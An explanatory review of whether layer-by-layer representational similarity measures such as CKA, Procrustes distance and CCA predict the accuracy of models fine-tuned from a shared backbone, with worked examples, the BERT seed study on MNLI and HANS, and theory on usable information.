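# Does layer-by-layer representational similarity predict the task performance of models fine-tuned from one pretrained backbone?

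## The belief, and the question put precisely

Developers usually build a language or image model in two stages. They first train a large network, called the backbone, on a broad body of text or images. Then they or someone else fine-tune it, which means training it further on a particular task with far less data. One backbone can have thousands of fine-tuned descendants. To study how these descendants relate to one another, researchers often feed the same inputs to two of them, record their internal activations, and compute a score for how similar the activations are.

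It is then easy to assume that models with similar internal representations will also perform similarly. This assumption should be easiest to test on models fine-tuned from one backbone, because so much else about them is the same.

### One backbone, a hundred fine-tuned models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, provide an unusually clean case. They took one copy of BERT, an early and much-studied language model, and fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. BERT doesn't output these labels by itself, so they added a small classifier, called a head, that turns its last activations into one of the three labels. The runs differed only in the head's random starting weights and the order of the training examples, both of which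 are set by a random number called the seed.

The version of BERT they used has 12 layers, and each layer turns the output of the one below into 768 new numbers. If someone feeds in 1,000 sentence pairs and keeps the 768 numbers that layer 7 produces for each, they get a table with 1,000 rows and 768 columns. This table is the layer's representation of those inputs. Representational similarity is a score for how alike two such tables are. The most common score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1. Another way to examine a layer is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the frozen representation to see what information it can read out.

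On new MNLI examples, the 100 models scored almost the same, between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which shallow word-matching gives the wrong answer. Some pairs swap the subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. HANS measures out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. "Downstream performance" can refer to accuracy on either MNLI or HANS, so the term is ambiguous unless the test is specified.

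Seeds still matter in much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three fine-tunings of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in seed. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, the seed with the lowest error rate on familiar data had the highest on another dataset.

### Who holds the belief, and what they want from it

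Some papers state the belief explicitly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says similarity is "strongly correlated" with downstream performance, citing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve. It also notes that the trend appeared with only one similarity measure. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports a "growing consensus" that good networks learn similar representations.

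The belief also affects how people interpret similarity figures. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared small pretrained image models, layer by layer, with a reference model trained on labelled images. It treated higher similarity to the reference as a sign of relevance to recognition, while acknowledging that similarity does not directly show whether downstream performance is good. A model pretrained with a method called MoCo-v3 matched the reference at almost every layer, while one pretrained with another method, MAE, matched it only in the lower layers. Yet after fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, the MAE model reached 78.0% accuracy and the MoCo-v3 model 76.8%. The MoCo-v3 model did better on small datasets, for example by 94.8% to 85.8% on a flower dataset with about 2,000 training images.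 A follow-up, *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2024), interpreted the low similarity in the upper layers as "inferior learning" and blamed it for the weak results on small datasets. That may well be right, but the same similarity pattern went with better performance on ImageNet and worse performance on small datasets.

People would like the belief to be true because labelled test data are expensive, and in specialised fields may not exist, whereas anyone with the two models and some unlabelled inputs can compute a similarity score. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, wanted to use a few hundred unlabelled images already at hand to learn how much general ability a model loses in fine-tuning. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) tries to use similarity to forecast, before any training, how well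 a transfer between models will work.

Similarity can also be used to choose among checkpoints, the saved states of training runs. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) presents a method that picks the checkpoint whose predictions best match a set of reference predictions, without labels from the target hospital or scanner. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) had earlier compared internal representations instead of outputs, ranking 5,400 image models by how closely each one's representation resembled those of other trained models. Similarity might also help with auditing, since findings about one model may carry over to a fine-tuned model that closely resembles it. *Model Stitching* (2023) raises the possibility that knowing whether two models encode similar information could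 give "soft guarantees of safe, fair, or robust AI".

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), the standard survey of the field, concludes that "one generally cannot expect functional and representational measures to correlate". It separates representational similarity, which concerns activations, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs. If two models give different answers, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the heads alone account for the difference, but two models can also reach the same answers through different representations. Models with a high similarity score can still give different answers, since every measure ignores certain differences by design and the head may depend on one of them. A correlation could still hold within some narrower population, and models fine-tuned from one backbone are the obvious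 candidate.

### Three claims that go under one name

"Similar models perform similarly" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

- (A) The more alike two fine-tuned models are, the smaller the gap between their accuracies.
- (B) The closer a fine-tuned model is to the best one, the better it scores.
- (C) A fine-tuned model's closeness to its backbone predicts how much it gains on the new task, or how much of its old ability it keeps.

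An auditor needs claim A, which is about pairs of models. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tests it directly by comparing each pair's CKA with the absolute difference in their accuracy. Claim A is of little help to someone choosing a checkpoint, because a small difference in accuracy doesn't show which model is better or whether either is good.

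That person needs claim B. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, built their tests around it. They explained in a footnote that weak models may be weak in different ways, so a weak model can be far from the good ones and even farther from other weak ones. In a made-up example, one model scores 85% and two score 70%. Each weak model is at distance 0.3 from the strong one, and the two weak ones are 0.5 apart. Claim B holds perfectly, but claim A fails because the two models with equal accuracy are the farthest apart. One difficulty with claim B is that finding the best model ordinarily requires the labels that similarity was supposed to replace. The 2019 ranking of 5,400 models avoided this problem by comparing each model with its peers, on the assumption that good models resemble one another.

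Claim C uses a different reference point, which changes the numbers a great deal. *RelateAnything* (2026) fine-tuned an image backbone to recognise relations between objects. Two runs with different training recipes ended with similar last-layer representations, both far from the backbone's. CKA at that layer was 0.94 between the two runs, but 0.58 between the backbone and its fine-tuned version.

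The result for claim C can also depend on whether performance means gain or retention. Xia fine-tuned CLIP, a model that can classify images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on, to recognise traffic signs. Updating all the weights gave 94.6% accuracy on the signs but kept only 7.0% of CLIP's original accuracy on a general image test. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, gave 80.8% on the signs and kept 67.2% of the original accuracy. The LoRA models were closer to the backbone (CKA 0.88 against 0.71), so here closeness went with better retention and a smaller gain. On pet breeds, the LoRA models were again closer to the backbone, but they had both better retention and a larger gain.

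So people read the same score in opposite ways. *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (Zu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a common expectation that a fine-tuned model should stay similar to its backbone, but reports high-performing models that had drifted far from theirs. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) treats low similarity to the backbone in the deeper layers as a sign of thorough adaptation.

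### Equal accuracy is not agreement

"Perform alike" can also mean two things: that two models have the same accuracy, or that they give the same answers. Two models that each get 80 of 100 items right agree on every item if they give the same wrong answers to the same 20, but disagree on 40 items if their failures don't overlap. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the disagreement rate is in general at least the difference between the two error rates and at most their sum (capped at 100%).

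Real fine-tuning runs fall between these limits. Any two of McCoy and colleagues' models, with error rates near 16%, could have disagreed on up to about 32% of the MNLI examples, but the average pair disagreed on 6.9%. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all 100 were wrong on 526, which suggests that the runs mostly learned the same things and that the same items were hard across runs. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, found looser agreement on some tasks when they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On COPA, a small test of causal reasoning, average accuracy was 73.2% and the average pair of runs gave the same answer on only 67.6% of items.

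A similarity score could therefore track agreement between models well but their accuracy gap poorly. Two models that make quite different mistakes may have different representations but happen to have the same accuracy. For this reason, ReSi, a benchmark for similarity measures, tests agreement and accuracy gaps separately. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), one ReSi test correlates representational similarity with the difference in accuracy, and another with item-by-item differences in predictions, both across models that differ only in training seed.

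### What "predicts" has to mean

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the models once by similarity and once by performance, then compares the two rankings. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed and near 0 when they are unrelated. It ignores how large the differences between models are.

Ding and colleagues turned this into a procedure for claim B. They collected a set of representations, took the most accurate one as the reference, and computed each of the others' distance from the reference and shortfall in accuracy. They then calculated the rank correlation between the distances and the shortfalls. They expected values well below 1 even for a good measure, because a measure should reflect every important difference between representations and accuracy reflects only one. For claim A, the same calculation uses pairs of models. A hundred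 models make 4,950 pairs, but each model appears in 99 of them, so the pairs provide much less evidence than 4,950 independent observations would.

A correlation in one set of models is still not a prediction. A prediction needs a specified layer, preferably chosen in advance. With 12 layers and the five measures that Ding and colleagues compare, there are 60 correlations, and about three would pass the usual 5% significance test even if similarity were unrelated to performance. A prediction also needs a direction fixed in advance. One of Xia's signals, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over an image, had an average correlation of 0.86 with retention within each dataset and training method, ignoring sign. With the sign fixed beforehand, the average fell to 0.39.

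The pattern must also hold for models that were not used to find it. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how much a result can shrink on new data. Choosing the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test items gained 1.33 points over the final checkpoint on that half, but only 0.05 points on the other half. Results can hold up even less well on new models than on new test items. *To Align or Not To Align* includes a predictor of how well models keep their performance when their weights are merged, fitted to facts such as model family and size. It scored 0.91 on a random held-out sample, but −0.54 on held-out cases from a training approach absent from the fitting data.

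Similarity can only predict performance if performance also differs enough between models. In the running case, MNLI accuracy spans only 1.2 points, and the random choice of the 9,815 test examples alone can shift the gap between two runs by about a quarter of a point. A weak correlation with MNLI accuracy would therefore be hard to interpret. The OOD scores span 66 points on one type of item, which leaves far more variation to predict.

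### Why a shared backbone makes the cleaner test

Researchers could instead download a few dozen public models and correlate similarity with performance across all of them. But these models differ in architecture, size, training data and training objective, and any of these could affect both similarity and performance. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) makes this point in a study of 25 BERT models that differ only in their pretraining seed, so size, data and objective cannot drive the correlation. Fine-tuning models from one backbone also gives them the same starting weights, and makes it clear which layers to compare, since layer 7 of one model corresponds exactly to layer 7 of another.

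Some confounds (outside factors that affect both similarity and performance) still remain: training length, learning rate, which weights are frozen, model size if a study pools backbones of different sizes, and the shared starting point, which can keep all the models similar whatever they learn.

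## How the similarity of two layers is measured

Models fine-tuned from one backbone have matching layers, but a researcher must still make several choices to compute a similarity score. To compare two of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models at layer 7, the researcher has to choose a set of inputs, run both models on them, turn the activations into two tables with one row per input, centre the tables, and apply a measure. Most of these choices can change the score, some by a lot.

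### From inputs to two tables

Both models must get the same inputs in the same order, since every measure assumes that each row describes the same input in both tables. The score holds only for those inputs. Two models might look alike on ordinary MNLI sentence pairs but quite different on the subject-object swaps in HANS. Ding and colleagues use ordinary MNLI sentences even when they want to predict out-of-distribution accuracy. This setup is realistic, because someone who had the out-of-distribution inputs and their labels could measure the accuracy directly.

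At each layer, BERT produces 768 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). A 30-token sentence pair therefore has 30 vectors at layer 7, which must be reduced to one row. One option is to keep a single token's vector. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every input, and the head uses only that marker's final vector. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) keeps the start marker's vector for BERT and its variant ALBERT, and the last token's vector for SmolLM2, a text-generating model. In each case, this is the vector that the classifier receives. Text-generating models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text.

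The other option is pooling, which combines the vectors of all the tokens. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), mean pooling averages the vectors and dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each column, which preserves such a signal but is more sensitive to outliers. In its tests, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in text, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) averages the token vectors or joins the last few end to end, and reports that the last token alone gave similar patterns but a weaker signal.

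The choice of which tokens to average can more than double the similarity score. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and measured how well its last-layer representation matched an image model's representation of the pictures. Averaging over the prompt's tokens gave a score of 0.184, while averaging over the 128 tokens that Qwen then generated gave 0.410. However, generated tokens complicate comparisons between fine-tuned models, because if each model writes its own continuation, the score partly reflects differences in what they wrote.

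Before BERT's first layer, the start marker has the same vector for every input, so centring leaves a table of zeros and makes most similarity scores undefined. Averaging the vectors of all tokens in each input (mean pooling) avoids this.

Centring subtracts each column's average over the inputs, which removes any constant offset. Some measures also require rescaling, which divides the whole table by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Rescaling can affect how well a measure performs. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they rescale. In a test of whether a measure can separate BERT models trained with different shares of random labels, the version with rescaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect separation.

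### Four inputs, three tables

A made-up example with four inputs and two units shows how the measures differ. Each input's label is the sign of its second coordinate in A.

| Input | Label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | (5, 0.5) | (5, 0) | (5, 5) |
| 2 | − | (5, −0.5) | (5, 0) | (5, −5) |
| 3 | + | (−5, 0.5) | (−5, 0) | (−5, 5) |
| 4 | − | (−5, −0.5) | (−5, 0) | (−5, −5) |

B is A with the second coordinate set to zero, and C is A with the second coordinate multiplied by ten. A probe can predict the label perfectly from A or C. No classifier can get more than 50% accuracy from B, because inputs 1 and 2 have identical representations but different labels, as do inputs 3 and 4.

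### CKA and Procrustes distance

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. CKA compares which inputs have similar representations in each network, so it doesn't require matching the units of one network to the units of the other. Statisticians had known its linear version since the 1970s as the RV coefficient.

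For each table, take the dot product of every row with every other row. In A, input 1 has a dot product of 24.75 with input 2, −24.75 with input 3 and −25.25 with input 4. In B the same three numbers are 25, −25 and −25, and in C they are 0, 0 and −50. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between two such grids of numbers, read as long lists. For centred tables X and Y it simplifies to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

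where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. In the example all the matrices are diagonal, so the arithmetic is short:

CKA(A, B) = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995

CKA(A, C) = (100² + 10²) / (√(100² + 1²) × √(100² + 100²)) ≈ 0.71

So CKA rates the table that lost the label as almost identical to A, and the table that kept it as clearly different.

The reason becomes visible when each table is split into its principal directions. Each direction has a pattern over the inputs (u for X, v for Y) and a size, the squared singular value (λ for X, μ for Y), which is proportional to the variance along that direction. Kornblith and colleagues show that

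CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² × √Σμⱼ²)

Every match between two patterns therefore counts in proportion to the product of their sizes. The first coordinate of A spreads the inputs ten times as widely as the second, so its λ is 100 times as large. When A is compared with a similar table, the first direction contributes 10,000 to the numerator and the second contributes 1. The largest directions dominate the similarity score, and removing a small direction can leave it almost unchanged. Ding and colleagues found the same effect when they deleted small directions from real BERT layers.

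CKA stays the same if the whole table is rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, or if its units are reordered. Another version uses a Gaussian (RBF) kernel, which replaces the dot product with a similarity that falls with distance, at a rate set by the kernel's bandwidth. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) cites a theorem that the two versions converge as the bandwidth grows, so using an RBF kernel with a wide bandwidth does little to avoid the linear version's weaknesses.

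Orthogonal Procrustes distance takes a more direct route. It rotates (and if necessary reflects) one table to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures what distance is left. The best rotation has a known solution, which gives

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

Without rescaling, the distance from A to B is 1 and the distance from A to C is 9. If each table is first scaled to a norm of 1, the distances are about 0.10 and 0.67, on a scale from 0 to √2. Ding and colleagues use the squared distance, which ranges from 0 to 2 and is about 0.01 and 0.45 for these pairs. Squaring preserves the ranking of the distances, so it doesn't change a Spearman correlation.

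Procrustes distance thus has the same flaw as CKA in this example, but it gives small directions more weight because its formula adds singular values, while CKA's numerator adds their squares. When A is compared with itself, the two directions contribute 100 and 1 to the Procrustes sum, and 10,000 and 1 to CKA's numerator. Procrustes distance is unaffected by the same changes as CKA, unless rescaling is omitted, in which case it also depends on overall scale.

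Ignoring rotations makes sense for networks trained from different random initializations, because unit 300 in one has no particular relation to unit 300 in the other. Models fine-tuned from one backbone start with identical units, so unit 300 probably still does a similar job in both after fine-tuning. For these models, a measure that ignores rotations may discard useful information.

### CCA measures

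Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. That correlation is ρ₁. It then looks for the next-best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until the narrower table, with p columns, has no directions left. Mean CCA is the average:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p

Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, mean CCA gives a direction with tiny variance the same weight as the one with the largest variance. Invertible linear changes don't affect mean CCA, and the stretching that turns A into C is one of these, so mean CCA(A, C) is 1. Between A and B, the first correlation is 1 and the second is 0, which gives a mean of 0.5. The second is 0 because nothing left in B correlates with A's second coordinate.

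In this example, CCA is the only measure that puts C closer to A than B is, and this result depends on B's column of zeros. Removing that column leaves B with one column, so p is 1 and mean CCA(A, B) rises to 1.

Two variants try to give less weight to unimportant directions. SVCCA first drops the smallest principal directions, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance, and then computes mean CCA. In A the first coordinate happens to hold 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA discards the label before the comparison starts and gives 1 for both pairs. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but weights them:

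PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

Here hᵢ is the i-th canonical pattern over the inputs and xⱼ is column j of X, so a pattern gets more weight the more of X it accounts for. Between A and B the weights are 10 and 1, and PWCCA is 10/11, or about 0.91. Between A and C it is 1. The order of the tables matters because the weights come from only one of them. Weighting by B instead of A gives 1 for A and B. The weights also depend on individual columns, which rotation mixes together, so the survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists PWCCA as unaffected only by overall scale and constant offsets, even though the correlations it averages are unaffected by any invertible linear change.

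Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore such changes. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer can undo any invertible linear change by adjusting its weights, so the network as a whole need not behave differently. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to these changes, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most. They also found that networks trained from different random starts share these directions, which suggests that the amount of variation carries information. The example supports both sides. An unrestricted probe reads the label equally well from A and C, but on A it needs a weight ten times as large to give an equally clear answer.

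The example was also designed to make CKA misleading. If the label were the sign of the first coordinate, B would be a perfect substitute for A, and a CKA of 0.99995 would be the right score. Telling which case applies requires the labels or some other information about the head.

CCA also has a practical problem. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by invertible linear changes gives all full-rank tables the same score once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With 768 units and 500 sentence pairs, mean CCA would typically be 1 for any two models. Using somewhat more inputs than units only partly solves this. For two unrelated random tables with 768 columns and 1,000 inputs, the average squared correlation should be about 768/999, or 0.77.

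### Nearest neighbours

Neighbourhood measures drop most of the geometry and keep only which inputs lie closest together. For each input, take its k nearest neighbours in X and its k nearest neighbours in Y, and divide the number of inputs in both sets by the number in at least one. The score is the average over all inputs:

overlap(X, Y) = average over i of |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / |Nₓ(i) ∪ Nᵧ(i)|

In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues use cosine similarity by default to decide which inputs are close. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a layer's representations then doesn't change the score, but the score also doesn't depend on where distant inputs are, so two clusters of inputs could move far apart without changing it.

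With k = 1, A and B overlap perfectly, because input 1 is closest to input 2 in both, and input 3 to input 4. This measure also does not detect the lost label. In C, input 1 is equally close to inputs 2 and 3, so the result depends on how the software breaks ties. The overlap with A is 1 if the second coordinate of C is ±4.9 instead of ±5, and 0 if it is ±6. CKA falls from 0.73 to 0.58 over the same range. Averaging over thousands of inputs smooths out such jumps, but the choice of k can still affect the result.

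*RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for CKNNA, a hybrid measure that computes CKA using only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both tables. If every pair counts as neighbours, CKNNA is the same as ordinary CKA.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | What it weighs most | A and B (label lost) | A and C (label kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | Largest directions, very heavily | 0.99995 | 0.71 |
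| Procrustes distance, rescaled (0 = same) | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | Largest directions, less heavily | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear change | All directions equally | 0.5 | 1 |
| PWCCA, weighted by A | Overall scale | Directions that account for most of A | 0.91 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | Closest inputs | 1 | Tie |

### When inputs are few and dimensions many

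CKA can be high for two unrelated tables. The grid of dot products includes each input's product with itself, which is always positive. In a table of random numbers with many columns, the vectors for different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so these self-products are by far the largest entries. They sit on the diagonal of both grids, so the grids look alike.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the score of two unrelated random tables. When both have P columns and N inputs, the approximation reduces to P / (P + N + 1). For BERT's 768 columns, this is about 0.88 with 100 inputs, 0.43 with 1,000, and 0.07 with the 9,815 MNLI examples on which McCoy and colleagues scored their models. With 300 inputs, about the number of images Xia hoped would be enough, it is 0.72. Real layers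 have correlated columns, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions, and their scores should be inflated less than this.

Murphy and colleagues also tested the problem on real data. They compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures, then shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA barely fell, and for one type of recording it did not fall at all. Islam and colleagues found a similar pattern in synthetic data, where CKA between two clouds of points with no correspondence rose as the number of dimensions grew. Shuffling the rows of one table is an easy check for this problem. If the score stays high, it is little evidence that the two models treat particular inputs alike.

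The usual remedy is debiased CKA. It sets the diagonals of both grids to zero and corrects for the centring. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the standard formula. Let K and L be the two grids with zero diagonals, n the number of inputs (at least four), and **1** a column of ones, so that **1**ᵀK**1** is the sum of all entries in K. Then

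H(K, L) = [tr(KL) − 2 × **1**ᵀKL**1** / (n − 2) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

and debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L)). The result can be negative, and it is close to 0 for unrelated tables. A small bias remains, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. In the four-input example, debiasing leaves the score for A and B above 0.9999 but lowers the score for A and C from 0.71 to 0.51. It corrects for the small number of inputs, but it doesn't make CKA any more sensitive to small directions.

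Chun and colleagues also describe an error in the opposite direction, which makes similarity look too low when researchers record only some of a layer's units. By their approximation, debiased CKA is about 0.5 instead of 1 when two identical representations spread evenly over 100 dimensions and researchers sample 100 units from each. The error mainly affects brain recordings, but it could also arise when researchers store a random subset of units to save memory.

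The inflation may matter less for models fine-tuned from one backbone than these figures suggest. All pairs have the same width and can be compared on the same inputs, so the inflation is probably similar for each pair and changes their ranking little. It matters more when a study pools models of different widths.

### From one layer to the whole model

The methods described so far give one score for each pair of layers. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another gives a grid of scores, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap. For two 12-layer models, the grid has 144 cells. The 12 cells on the diagonal compare layers at the same depth, and the rest compare layers at different depths, such as layer 7 of one model and layer 9 of the other.

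CKA owes much of its popularity to a test on such grids. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten 10-layer image networks from different random starts. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. This was true in 99.3% of cases with linear CKA, 11.1% with PWCCA and 1.4% with mean CCA.

The gap mostly disappeared in the same test on Transformers, the type of network that includes BERT. All the measures did reasonably well, and which did best depended on where in the layer the activations were read. Directly after the attention or feed-forward step, PWCCA matched 96.1% of layers and linear CKA 86.0%. After an earlier scaling step, CKA matched 95.6% and PWCCA 88.9%. A label like "layer 7" therefore doesn't fully describe what was measured. For models that share a backbone, the matching layers are already known, so success on this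 test is not much of a reason to prefer CKA.

Ding and colleagues compared pairs of BERT models that differed in pretraining seed. By PWCCA, the two models' seventh layers were further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own model. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance fell in between and could distinguish layers that were at least four or five steps apart. So for the same activations, the seed can appear to matter more than depth or much less, depending on the measure.

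Heatmaps made with CKA often show large blocks of similar layers. Islam and colleagues reproduced these blocks in an image network and, citing earlier work, attributed them to a few dominant inputs. When they restricted the comparison to nearest neighbours, the blocks faded in the later layers. A block may therefore reflect how the layers represent those few inputs.

To correlate similarity with performance, researchers have to reduce the grid of scores for each pair of models to fewer numbers. For the 4,950 pairs among 100 BERT models, full heatmaps would contain 712,800 scores and the diagonals alone 59,400. One approach is to average the diagonal, but this can hide where two models differ. A pair with a CKA of 0.95 at every layer has the same average as a pair with 1.0 at eleven layers and 0.4 at the last, though only the second pair differs greatly just before the head.

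Another approach is to compare only one layer from each model. ReSi uses the final hidden layer because, as *From Layers to Networks* explains, it feeds directly into the classifier, which ties the comparison to the model's predictions. The best layer may depend on how the activations are extracted. In Wang and colleagues' caption experiment, activations from prompt tokens matched the image model best in middle layers, while those from generated tokens matched it best in late layers.

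The third approach keeps all 12 diagonal scores and computes a separate correlation with performance at each depth. Only this approach tests the layer-by-layer version of the claim. It requires a correction for testing 12 correlations at once, and the scores of neighbouring layers are far from independent because each layer computes its output from the one below.

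## What theory says follows from similar representations

The case for expecting similar models to perform similarly has two premises:

1. Two layers with a high similarity score contain the same information about the inputs.
2. The later layers and the head of each model use that information in the same way.

If both are true, the two models give the same answers and so have the same accuracy. But either can fail.

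Premise 1 fails when the score gives too little weight to a direction that matters. In the four-input example, CKA stayed above 0.999 even though one table had lost the label. The premise can also fail on inputs that weren't used to compute the score.

Premise 2 can fail even if the two layers are identical. Suppose BERT's last layer contains one feature for word overlap and another for real entailment, and the two features agree on nearly all MNLI examples. One head could rely on overlap and another on entailment. The two models would then have the same representation and similar MNLI accuracy, but very different accuracy on HANS. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge in their ReSi benchmark that a difference in predictions may come from the classifier instead of the representation. The premise is even more demanding at layer 7, because five more layers and a head follow the representation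 being compared.

Premise 2 is unnecessary if a researcher discards both heads and fits a new one to each layer with the same procedure, as in probing. Most of the theory is about this case.

### Two layers that differ only by a rotation

Suppose two models' last-layer tables, X and Y, satisfy Y = XQ, where Q is a rotation or reflection, so QQᵀ = I. A linear classifier multiplies each row by a weight matrix W, adds a constant b for each label, and picks the label with the highest total. If a linear classifier is refitted to each table, the best one for X scores the same as the best one for Y.

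To prove this, take any classifier (W, b) for X and use V = QᵀW with the same b on Y:

YV + b = XQQᵀW + b = XW + b

Each label gets the same score from both layers on every input, so the predictions are the same. Conversely, any V for Y has the counterpart W = QV for X. The two layers therefore allow the same sets of predictions and have the same maximum accuracy. Penalizing the Frobenius norm of the weights doesn't change this, because QᵀW has the same norm as W.

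Without a penalty, the proof works for any invertible linear change M, with V = M⁻¹W. It fails when a penalty is added because M⁻¹W can be much larger than W.

The relation Y = XQ must hold on the test inputs as well as the inputs used to compute the score. The representations of 500 sentence pairs span at most 500 of BERT's 768 dimensions. A rotation could match all 500 perfectly and still fail on a test pair whose representation lies partly outside that span.

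If two layers of the same width have a CKA of exactly 1, they differ only by a rotation or reflection, a uniform rescaling and a constant offset, so the proof applies to them (apart from the effect of rescaling on a weight penalty). It doesn't extend to a CKA of 0.95. Take a made-up layer with 768 principal directions, one with variance 100 and the other 767 with variance 1 each. If someone deletes all 767 small directions, the CKA between the original and what is left is

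√(100² / (100² + 767)) ≈ 0.96

The deleted directions held 88% of the variance, and any label that depended on them can no longer be recovered from the remaining directions. The deletion does show up in the rescaled Procrustes distance, which is 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.41.

When similarity is imperfect, a score alone cannot guarantee that two models give the same answers. Suppose both models use the same head, rotated to fit, and that after the best rotation their representations of an input still differ by a vector of length r. This difference can change the margin by which label s beats label t by at most r × ‖wₛ − wₜ‖, where wₛ and wₜ are the head's weights for the two labels. Both models give the same answer if one model's top label beats every other label by more than the bound for that label. A similarity score summarises the differences over all inputs but doesn't include the margins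 or the head's weights, so two pairs of models could both score 0.95 even if one pair agrees on every answer and the other disagrees on many.

When models keep their own heads, even identical representations don't guarantee similar task performance. If X and Y are identical but one head has weights W and the other −W (with no bias terms), the heads rank the labels in opposite orders. This is unlikely on familiar inputs because the models were trained on the same labels, not because their layers are similar.

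### Similarity as usable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, start from information instead of geometry. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two models' representations of a random input X. The conditional mutual information I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is what Z₂ adds about the input for someone who already has Z₁. They define the two representations as similar if

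I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

so that neither adds anything to the other. Functional similarity for a task has the same definition, with the correct answer in place of the input.

Two layers that hold the same information about the input (representational similarity) also hold the same information about any task whose answer depends only on the input (functional similarity). The converse is false, because two layers can hold the same information about a task while discarding different irrelevant details. Functional similarity on a detailed task also provably carries over to coarser versions of it. For example, two layers that are equivalent for the three MNLI labels are still equivalent after "contradiction" and "neither" are merged into "not entailment".

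This definition is too easy to satisfy. A layer that gives each input a different vector contains, in principle, all the information needed to identify that input. Any two such layers therefore count as similar, even if one belongs to an untrained network. Almudévar and Ortega also define similarity relative to a family of predictors, such as all linear maps, and count only the information that this family can extract, which they call usable information. Under this definition, two layers are similar if some map in the family turns Z₁ into Z₂ without loss and another turns Z₂ back into Z₁.

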